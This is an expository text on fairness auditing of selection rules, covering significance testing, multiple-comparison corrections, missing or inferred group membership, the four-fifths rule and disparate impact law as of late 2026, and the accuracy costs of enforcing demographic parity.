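The z-test becomes unreliable when counts are low. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compare each group with everyone else and use a large-sample test only if both sides have at least 30 people selected and 30 rejected. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method that starts from a flat prior, which favours no particular set of rates, and updates it with the observed counts. They then simulate many plausible values of the gap and take the middle 95%.

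Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. When a rule rejects 90% of people overall, Ferrara and colleagues find that their test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are rejected. The probability of 35 rejections in a row at that rate is about 2.5%, the most that a two-sided 5% test allows in one direction.

They also compared their method with a fixed cut-off of 0.1 on 20 random splits of the Adult data and of COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. For one small group in COMPAS, the cut-off found a violation in roughly half of the splits, while their test gave the same answer every time. This consistency is weak evidence for their test, since a test with little power will consistently find nothing. Their test also detected a gap in a large Adult group that the cut-off missed, which is stronger evidence.

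### Testing many groups

If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and every true gap is zero, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This is the *multiple comparisons problem*, and it worsens quickly as auditors combine attributes. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example in which three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 subgroups. Testing each subgroup at the 5% level would produce about 130 false alarms even if the rule treated every group identically.

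The demographic parity difference is the gap between the highest and lowest measured selection rates, so with many groups it can be large by chance alone. Among ten equally large groups with identical true rates, this gap has an average z of about 2.2. An auditor who ran an ordinary z-test on just the highest and lowest groups would often find a "significant" gap.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* limits the share of false alarms among the groups that an auditor flags. It uses p-values, where a *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the true gap is zero. The auditor ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k/m × 0.05. The auditor then finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit and flags the groups at ranks 1 to k. Here is an example with five groups:

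| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Without a correction, the auditor would flag four groups. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which applies the limit of 0.01 to every test, would flag only one. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged groups at or below 5% if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. Tests on overlapping groups, such as women and women under 25, are not independent.

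Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use this correction in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* to flag groups whose rates differ from the overall rate by more than a chosen tolerance. In COMPAS, they found a significantly higher rate of positive predictions for African-American men under 25.

### Missing and guessed group membership

These calculations assume the auditor knows who belongs to which group. Suppose a firm selects 40 of 100 women, 50 of 100 men and 20 of 40 people whose sex it did not record. Leaving out the last group gives a gap of 10 points in favour of men. If the unrecorded people selected were all men and those rejected were all women, the gap would be 25 points. If the reverse were true, women would be ahead by about 8 points. A larger sample with the same share of missing records would not narrow this range.

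American lenders often have no data on race, because the law bars credit card and car loan companies from requiring applicants to state it. Regulators have instead estimated each person's probable race from surname and address. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can distort the measured gap in approval rates. In its example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, home to 70 members of group a and 30 of group b, and rejects everyone in a poor neighbourhood, where the numbers are reversed. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns all residents to their neighbourhood's majority group would calculate rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

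Chen and colleagues propose counting each person fractionally instead, so that every resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group a and 0.3 of a member of group b. In the example, this gives the correct gap of 40 points. The method works when, among people with the same address (or whatever other information the auditor uses to infer group), decisions do not depend on group membership. Otherwise it can be badly wrong. If the lender approved all of group a and none of group b, the true gap would be 100 points, but the fractional method would give only 16.

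In about 17 million American mortgage records that included the applicants' race, assigning people to their most likely group overstated racial gaps in approval, while the fractional method understated them. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that such clues generally cannot determine the true gap. An auditor can still estimate a range. In *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues derive the error in a group's selection rate from the average error in the guessed probabilities among the people selected and the average among those rejected. Both averages are unknown, so the auditor tries plausible values for each and reports the resulting range of disparities.

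### What a careful report contains

A careful report gives the selection rates, the group sizes and an uncertainty interval for each gap. It also states how many comparisons the auditor made, how the auditor corrected for them, and how many people's group membership was missing or guessed. If it includes the demographic parity difference, it should also give the difference that chance alone would produce with groups of those sizes.

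The auditor must also decide whether to presume that a model is fair or unfair until the data show otherwise. Tang and colleagues issue a "certificate of fairness" when the data do not rule out a gap of zero, so a certificate is easier to get with less data. Himmelreich and colleagues call the presumption of fairness the "optimist's" approach. Their "pessimist" presumes unfairness, so a model can fail simply because a group is small.

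A third verdict, "inconclusive", avoids both problems. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), the health-care company Anterior audits error rates with a tolerance of 5 points and treats comparisons with less than 80% power as inconclusive.

Verdicts are also less stable when the interval contains the pass mark. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran the same models with different numerical settings, such as arithmetic precision. This changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark of 0.05, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

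With a tolerance of 0.1 in either direction, the rule that selected 45% and 50% of two groups of 5,000 passes because its whole interval, 0.03 to 0.07, is within the tolerance. The result for the rule that selected one of ten people in one group and two of ten in the other is inconclusive because its interval, −0.21 to 0.41, extends beyond the tolerance in both directions.

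## The four-fifths rule in employment law

The best-known threshold for selection rates is the *four-fifths rule* in US employment law. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of *adverse impact* if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8). The rule helps agencies decide which hiring practices need a justification, but it does not settle whether an employer has broken the law.

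The 80% test began in California, where the state's fair employment commission convened a panel of 32 professionals in 1971 and published the test the next year. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted it in their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Guidelines apply to tests, interviews, experience requirements and any other procedure employers use to hire, promote or dismiss people.

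### What the rule compares

The rule compares selection rates among the people who applied for a particular job. EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* gives an example with four groups:

| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Below 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1.00 | No |
| Black | 51% | 0.85 | No |
| Hispanic | 48% | 0.80 | No |
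| American Indian | 45% | 0.75 | Yes |

Each ratio divides a group's selection rate by the white rate, which is the highest. Only the American Indian ratio is below four-fifths. Employers need not make the comparison for very small groups, generally those that make up less than 2% of both the local labour force and the applicants.

The EEOC calls the 80% figure a "rule of thumb" and gives examples of exceptions in both directions. Suppose an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, above the 0.8 threshold. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures come from a large sample and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

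In another example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, a ratio of 0.75. But if the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies would not normally act on such a small difference unless it persisted over time.

The agencies chose a simple ratio over a significance test because such tests often miss large, real gaps when an employer hires few people. The Guidelines (EEOC, 2024) also allow for unusual applicant pools. If a recruitment drive attracts many women who would not normally apply, their selection rate may fall even though the employer treats them no differently.

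When a procedure has an adverse impact, the Guidelines generally require the employer to *validate* it, which means producing evidence that it is job-related. If the procedure is a test, the employer could show that people with higher scores later do the job better, that the test is a sample of the work, or that it measures a trait the job requires.

### How a disparate impact case differs from a parity requirement

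The Supreme Court established disparate impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

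Suppose an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the employer violates demographic parity. In a disparate impact case, that gap is only the beginning. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for narrowing the law, also describes what each side must prove:

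| Issue | Who must prove it | What that could mean here |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice | The applicants | They identify a written test as the source of the problem |
| Causation | The applicants | They show that the test, and not something else, caused the gap |
| Business necessity | The employer | It shows that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity |
| A less discriminatory alternative | The applicants | They identify an equally effective test with a smaller gap, which the employer refuses to adopt |

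If the applicants prove the first two points and the employer cannot justify the test, the applicants win. If the employer does justify it, the applicants can win only by proving the last point, so a test with an impact ratio of 0.5 can be lawful.

The first two requirements come from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were non-white, while most people in the company's other jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that these figures were not enough, because the workers had to identify the practice that caused the imbalance. The Court also required the workers to disprove the company's business justification, but Congress moved that burden to the employer in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

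Equal selection rates do not protect an employer either. Rejecting someone because of their race is unlawful whatever the group's overall rate.

### *Ricci* and the risk of changing the results

An employer that changes its results to raise a low impact ratio may break the law in a different way. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, had used exams to decide which firefighters to consider for promotion. Black and Hispanic candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, well below the four-fifths line. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit.

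The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city had acted based on race. To justify such a step, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable. The low pass rates alone did not meet that standard, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

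The ruling leaves employers more freedom before a test, when they may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. Title VII separately forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different pass marks on the basis of race or sex. An employer that equalised selection rates by setting a separate threshold for each group would therefore run a serious legal risk.

The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, arguing that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It supports this with a voting-rights ruling and a dissent in a school admissions case, so the argument is less settled in employment law than the holding in *Ricci*.

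### The rule as a general test of fairness

Machine learning researchers often call a model fair if its lowest impact ratio is above 0.8, whatever the model is for. Fairlearn argues that the threshold is not valid outside American federal employment law. It also warns that passing can give developers a false sense of legal safety, and that a lawful decision is not necessarily fair. It recommends work by Watkins and co-authors, who criticise machine learning researchers for treating the four-fifths rule as the whole of disparate impact law.

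Even in hiring, a program that checks only the ratio would give the wrong answer in the agencies' own examples. It would pass the arrest-record policy, which has a ratio of 0.94, and fail the employer with 19 hires, which has a ratio of 0.75. It also could not account for whether a test was job-related. In *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, Bobko and Roth (2004) acknowledge the rule's intuitive appeal but find many ambiguities in its definition and use.

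These objections apply to the 0.8 threshold more than to the ratio itself, which is still a useful description of a gap.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no pass mark. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

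The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The federal Guidelines do not require comparisons for these combinations. If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into categories, the auditor uses selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor uses *scoring rates*, the share of each group's members who score above the median for the whole sample.

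The ratio of selection rates at the median score can differ greatly from the ratio at the employer's actual threshold. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it interviews about 6% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of about 0.66.

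An employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144. The published figures could still prompt a claim under other discrimination laws.

### Quotas or unjustified barriers

Critics of disparate impact law argue that it pushes employers towards quotas. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so nearly every employer is exposed to a claim. Justifying a requirement can be expensive. Under the Guidelines, the documentation for a validation study has 19 to 34 "essential" elements, depending on the type of study. If equalising selection rates is cheaper than defending a test, an employer has an incentive to equalise them, even by considering race.

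The Guidelines support this argument, because under them the agencies usually do not examine the separate stages of a selection process that has no adverse impact overall. An employer with an unjustified test could therefore avoid scrutiny by favouring the disadvantaged group at interview. That would be unlawful disparate treatment, but the overall impact ratio would not reveal it.

Defenders argue that comparing selection rates exposes barriers that have nothing to do with the job. If *Griggs* had required proof of intent, Duke Power could have kept both of its requirements. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes a similar case for automated hiring in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She warns that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. In such cases, a gap in selection rates may be the first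 sign of a problem.

Much of the disagreement is about how hard it should be to justify a practice. The Office of Legal Counsel would require only that a practice be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. It would presume that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are job-related. This would greatly reduce the incentive to use quotas, but it would also protect requirements much like those the Court struck down in *Griggs*.

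The opinion distinguishes *Griggs* by pointing to signs of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But under the opinion's approach, a test of no proven value could survive a legal challenge if its connection to the job was merely plausible. The opinion's argument about quotas rests mainly on incentives and the example of *Ricci*, so it does not establish how often employers respond with quotas rather than better tests.

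### The legal position in December 2026

Disparate impact liability remains part of Title VII, but the federal government now largely opposes it. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directed agencies to give such cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). The order is in effect but cannot change the statute.

In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that this opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. Workers can still sue. Former EEOC leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

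Several agencies have acted on the Guidelines, with different legal results:

- The Office of Personnel Management, or OPM, removed them from its federal hiring regulations through an interim final rule, which took effect on 31 July 2026. Federal agencies must still use job-related hiring procedures.
- The Department of Labor (2026) issued a final rule ending its regulations for federal contractors under an earlier executive order. HR Daily Advisor reports that the rule, effective on 26 October, also removed the department's text of the Guidelines.
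- The EEOC has not completed its own rescission. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes separate plans to rescind the interpretive provisions and the record-keeping provisions. The agency later sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It does not appear to have published a final rule by early December, so its text, including the four-fifths rule, remains in force.

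The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing disparate impact cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the agency announced the change in August 2026, arguing that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

A case before the Supreme Court could affect the doctrine more widely. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that it concerns four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The share of Asian American students admitted fell after the school district began to consider the poverty levels of applicants' schools. Parents sued, alleging intentional discrimination. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with the applicant pool, meaning that their selection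 rate was no lower than the overall rate.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a neutral policy intentionally discriminates against it. The pending case does not involve Title VII, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could have implications for employment.

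Some state requirements do not depend on the federal Guidelines. In Illinois, employers that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to choose whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants who do and do not advance, and the state examines the data for racial bias. Like Local Law 144, the Illinois law requires data on selection but does not set 80% as a passing threshold.

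## Enforcing equal selection rates and the cost in accuracy

An organisation that wants equal selection rates can alter the data before it trains a model, constrain the training, or set a separate threshold for each group afterwards.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the data | Training records with each person's group and label | Reweight, relabel or transform the records to weaken their link with group membership | A new data set for training an ordinary model |
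| Constrained training | The same records and a maximum gap | Search for the most accurate model within that limit | A model that can work without knowing anyone's group |
| Group thresholds | Scores from a finished model and each person's group | Choose thresholds that give every group the same selection rate | A decision rule that uses both score and group |

When base rates differ, none of these methods can produce a rule that is always right. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of two groups, with 60 qualified in group a and 30 in group b.

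### Altering the data

*Reweighting*, which Kamiran and Calders proposed, makes some training records count for more than others, so that the weighted base rates are equal. The weight for a member of group a with label y is

weight = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a and Y = y).

In the example, 45% of all applicants are qualified. Each qualified member of group a gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.75, and each qualified member of group b gets 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.15 = 1.5. Unqualified applicants get weights of 1.375 in group a and 0.79 in group b. After weighting, each group counts as 45 qualified and 55 unqualified people.

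Other methods change the data. In relabelling, an organisation trains an ordinary model, then changes the labels of people near its threshold until the groups' base rates match. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2022) shifts and rescales each group's data towards a common distribution. The organisation can then use the altered data for many models without correcting each one.

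Altering the training data does not guarantee equal selection rates. Reweighting equalises the base rates but leaves the features unchanged, so a model that relies on years of experience can still select more people from the group with more experience.

### Constraining the training

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the most accurate model whose selection rate for each group is within ε of the overall rate. They combine the error rate and the limits into one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

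L = error rate + the sum, over all groups a, of λ⁺ₐ(rₐ − r − ε) + λ⁻ₐ(r − rₐ − ε).

Here rₐ is the group's selection rate and r is the overall rate. The penalties λ⁺ₐ and λ⁻ₐ apply when the group's rate is too high or too low, and they cannot be negative. The method is a game in which one player chooses models to make L small, and the other sets the penalties to make L large:

1. Start with equal penalties, which cancel out, so the first model is an ordinary one.
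2. Train the model that minimises L under the current penalties.
3. Raise the penalty for each limit that the model exceeds, relative to the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither player could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing strategy.

The final rule picks one of the trained models at random for each decision, so two applicants with identical records can get different results. An engineer who wants a single model can instead train one for each setting in a grid of penalties and keep the best. This takes a lot of computation when there are many groups, because even four groups require a three-dimensional grid.

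Step 2 needs only a learning algorithm that accepts different costs for different mistakes. Rejecting a qualified person costs 1. Selecting someone costs 1 if they are unqualified and 0 if they are qualified, plus an adjustment for their group:

δₐ = λₐ / pₐ − the sum of λ over all groups,

where λₐ = λ⁺ₐ − λ⁻ₐ and pₐ is the group's share of the population. If the selection rate is too high in group a and too low in group b, the net penalties might be 0.1 and −0.1. With equally large groups, the adjustments are then 0.2 and −0.2. Selecting a person whose probability of being qualified is p has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) + δ < p, or p > (1 + δ)/2. A model that can see the groups should therefore select members of group a above 0.6 and members of group b above 0.4.

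*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such methods, points out that the demographic parity difference can be as large as 2ε, because ε limits each group's distance from the overall rate. The difference can also be larger on new data than on the training data, especially for small groups.

### Setting a separate threshold for each group

The simplest method is to set a separate score threshold for each group. To select 45% of each group, the employer takes the applicants with the top 45% of scores in that group. If many applicants have the same score, there may be no threshold that selects exactly 45%, and the employer must choose among the tied applicants at random.

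If the scores are accurate probabilities, this is also the most accurate way to select 45% of each group, because it takes the people most likely to be qualified. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) derive the best thresholds for a given maximum gap. They also design two other methods that aim at the same rule, one by resampling the data and the other by weighting errors in training.

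A similar method works for numerical predictions, such as salaries. It ranks each person's prediction within their group, then replaces it with the average of every group's prediction at that rank, weighted by group size. If the 80th percentile is $70,000 in one of two equally large groups and $50,000 in the other, everyone at that percentile gets a predicted salary of $60,000.

The drawback is that the organisation must know each person's group and use it in the decision, which American employment law largely forbids.

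### The minimum number of errors

A perfect predictor would select the 60 qualified members of group a and the 30 qualified members of group b, so its demographic parity difference would be 0.30. A rule that selects the same number from each group must make at least 30 errors among the 200 applicants. If it selects k people from each group, with k between 30 and 60, it rejects at least 60 − k qualified members of group a and selects at least k − 30 unqualified members of group b. These two minimums add up to 30. Outside that range of k, the minimum number of errors is higher.

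| Selected from each group | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people selected | True positive rates (a, b) | False positive rates (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 30 from group b | 100%, 100% | 0%, 43% |
| 45 | 15 from group a | 15 from group b | 75%, 100% | 0%, 21% |
| 30 | 30 from group a | 0 | 50%, 100% | 0%, 0% |

All three rules are 85% accurate, but they have very different consequences. Selecting 60 from each group requires 120 jobs and rejects no qualified applicants. Selecting 30 from each requires 60 jobs and achieves parity entirely by rejecting qualified members of group a.

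Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general bound. Under exact demographic parity,

error rate in group a + error rate in group b ≥ |base rate of a − base rate of b|.

The proof starts from the fact that each error changes the number of people selected by one. A group's selection rate therefore cannot differ from its base rate by more than its error rate. If both groups have the same selection rate, their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. By the same argument, allowing a demographic parity difference of d lowers this minimum by d. In the example, allowing a difference of 0.1 reduces the minimum from 30 errors to 20.

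The bound adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size, so overall accuracy can be high even when one group's error rate is also high. Suppose group a has 900 members and group b has 100, with the same base rates as before. A rule could select every qualified member of group a, no unqualified ones, and 60 members of group b. It would make only 30 errors among 1,000 people, all of them in group b.

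### How much accuracy parity costs in practice

The bound limits the total number of errors, not the number that parity adds. An ordinary model that already makes 40 errors among the 200 applicants might lose little accuracy when its selection rates become equal.

The number of added errors depends on how many people are borderline. Rejecting someone whom the model would have selected adds 2p − 1 expected errors, where p is the probability that the person is qualified. That is 0.02 errors if p is 0.51 but 0.8 if p is 0.9. The best rule starts with the changes that add the fewest errors, so the number of errors added by each further cut in the gap tends to rise. Zeng and colleagues prove that it never falls.

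Agarwal and colleagues compared the methods on four data sets covering American incomes, re-offending, bar exam results and Dutch occupations. Almost all the methods substantially reduced the gap in selection rates with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on the Dutch data. Reweighting often left a substantial gap. Group thresholds brought the gap close to zero but sometimes caused more errors than constrained training did for a similar gap. The constrained models did at least as well as the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. But all the models had access to the protected attribute, so the comparison does not show how constrained training performs without it.

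Error counts also treat all mistakes as equally serious. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 American adults. Screening generally benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%, which includes 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. To screen the riskiest 85% of each group, a clinic would need thresholds of about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a useful test, and some White patients would get a test that was not worth its cost.

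The loss can also be small. The same researchers simulated a programme with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents, with the Black residents living farther from the courthouse on average. The most effective use of the money got 730 more people to court and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving each group half of the rides got 710 more people to court, a loss of about 3%.

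### Why parity conflicts with equalized odds

A rule's selection rate depends on the base rate and on how often the rule selects qualified and unqualified people. Since everyone selected is either qualified or unqualified,

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

Now suppose the rule satisfies equalized odds, so both groups have the same true positive rate, TPR, and the same false positive rate, FPR. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

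gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

If two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), their selection rates are equal only if their base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the rule selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about who is qualified.

In the hiring example, a rule with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% would select 58% of group a and 34% of group b. The gap is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, where 0.3 is the difference in base rates and 0.8 is TPR − FPR. A better rule would widen the gap and conflict more with demographic parity, because TPR − FPR would be closer to 1.

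Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give an example of a rule that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. A bank screens 8,000 mortgage applicants, with base rates of 33% for experienced workers and 10% for young workers. In both groups, the rule selects 30% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not, so it does no better than drawing names at random. Bargh and his co-authors recommend checking for a gap in base rates before enforcing demographic parity.

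A classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates. In the hiring example, selecting 60 people from each group gives both groups a true positive rate of 100%, but their false positive rates differ because their base rates differ.

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, extend the identity to rules that do not satisfy equalized odds:

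gap in selection rates = base rate of a × gap in TPR + (1 − base rate of a) × gap in FPR + gap in base rates × (TPR of b − FPR of b).

Each gap is group a's figure minus group b's. If group a has the higher base rate and the rule is informative in group b, the last term is positive. Parity then requires group b to have a higher true positive rate, a higher false positive rate, or both.

Rivas and Frank observed this shift in income-prediction models that they had also trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to the inputs. In a small neural network, limiting the gap between men's and women's average scores reduced the demographic parity difference from 18.3 to 10.0 points. High-earning men had been 8.7 points more likely than high-earning women to receive a positive prediction, but afterwards the women were 8.7 points more likely. Balanced accuracy, which gives high and low earners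 equal weight, fell from 77.5% to 74.3%. The reversal in a simpler model was only 3 points, within the variation across its three runs.

### Models that cannot see the group

Engineers can try to get around the ban on group thresholds with constrained training, which uses the protected attribute to train the model but removes it from the inputs used for decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argued in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such models still treat groups differently by using proxies.

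One study simulated 2,000 job applicants, with past hiring decisions based only on experience. The women had less experience than the men on average, and longer hair. An ordinary model was 96% accurate and had an impact ratio of 0.26. A model trained for parity, without access to sex, brought the selection rates close to equality by rewarding long hair, but its accuracy fell to 74%. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and hired some less experienced men with long hair.

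Few employers would record hair length, so Lipton and his colleagues also used data on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme. Men and women had similar admission rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to "rejected". The other features predicted sex only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, training for parity led the model to reject 43 applicants it would otherwise have admitted. Five of them were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

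Setting a separate threshold for each group preserves the order of candidates within the group. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for the same selection rates, this is at least as accurate as any rule that does not use group membership. They also compared group thresholds with a constrained model of that kind on five public data sets. At equal accuracy, group thresholds achieved an impact ratio of about 1 on four data sets. On the fifth, which covers incomes, they achieved 0.53, compared with 0.29 for the constrained model.

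These experiments tested only one constrained method, which controls an approximation of the gap, so some of the poor results may be specific to that method. On the credit data, it reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%, which made it easier for group thresholds to achieve parity at the same accuracy.

Later theory shows that using proxies is a general property of the best group-blind rules. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proves that the most accurate such rule adjusts each person's threshold according to the probability that they belong to each group. With the earlier adjustments of 0.2 and −0.2, someone whose features indicate a 90% chance of being in group a would face a threshold of 0.58, and someone with a 10% chance would face 0.42, whatever their actual group.

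Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove a similar result for numerical predictions. They also show that the best group-blind rules can reject a candidate when the bar is low but accept the same candidate when the bar is higher and fewer people succeed.

In *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, Hou and Zhang (2024) show that a classifier that cannot see group membership loses additional accuracy because of errors in predicting that membership. If the limit on the gap in selection rates is very strict, such a classifier may lose nearly all its predictive value. Their method adjusts a trained model so that, with a chosen probability, the gap on new data stays within the limit.

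This work shows that hiding the group attribute at decision time does not make a parity-constrained model neutral towards groups. The finding strengthens the original criticism but leaves open whether an organisation should use group-blind models.

### Group thresholds in eight evaluations

Narla tested how well group thresholds work in practice, using Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer. The study covered eight evaluations with up to three types of model in each, for 21 combinations. The table shows the demographic parity difference for *gradient boosting*, a method that combines many small decision trees.

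| Evaluation | Groups compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-offending (COMPAS) | Race | 0.857 | 0.571 |
| Income | Race | 0.302 | 0.373 |
| Bar exam | Race | 0.351 | 0.030 |
| Bar exam, prepared differently | Race | 0.342 | 0.014 |
| Consumer loans | Income band | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Agricultural loans | Business type | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Health care | Race | 0.092 | 0.013 |
| School mathematics | Sex | 0.237 | 0.215 |

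Across all the models, the method reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations that started above 0.2 but increased it in 3 of the 4 that started below 0.05. Narla therefore recommends measuring the initial gap before intervening.

The failures at high initial gaps mostly reflect how Narla measured the gaps. Some groups in the COMPAS and income test sets had very few people, and the COMPAS test set had only one Native American defendant. When Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap for gradient boosting fell from 0.361 to 0.200 on COMPAS and from 0.302 to 0.078 on income. Successes rose from 9 of 14 to 13 of 14.

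The remaining failure was a *random forest*, another method that combines decision trees, on the school data. Narla had chosen its thresholds on the records used to train it. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its scores on new people. Those thresholds increased the gap from 0.235 to 0.363, whereas thresholds chosen on separate records reduced it to 0.007. All of these figures are imprecise because the data set has only 395 pupils.

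The evidence that the method harms models with small initial gaps is weaker. The gap grew in three evaluations, by 0.001, 0.011 and 0.022, and ended below 0.04 each time. Two of these increases came from the agricultural loans. The eight evaluations also use only seven independent data sources.

The study also shows that parity can hide a change in how a model treats everyone. Before parity was enforced on the consumer loans, gradient boosting flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, but the share flagged had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter of borrowers, compared with an actual default rate of 20%.

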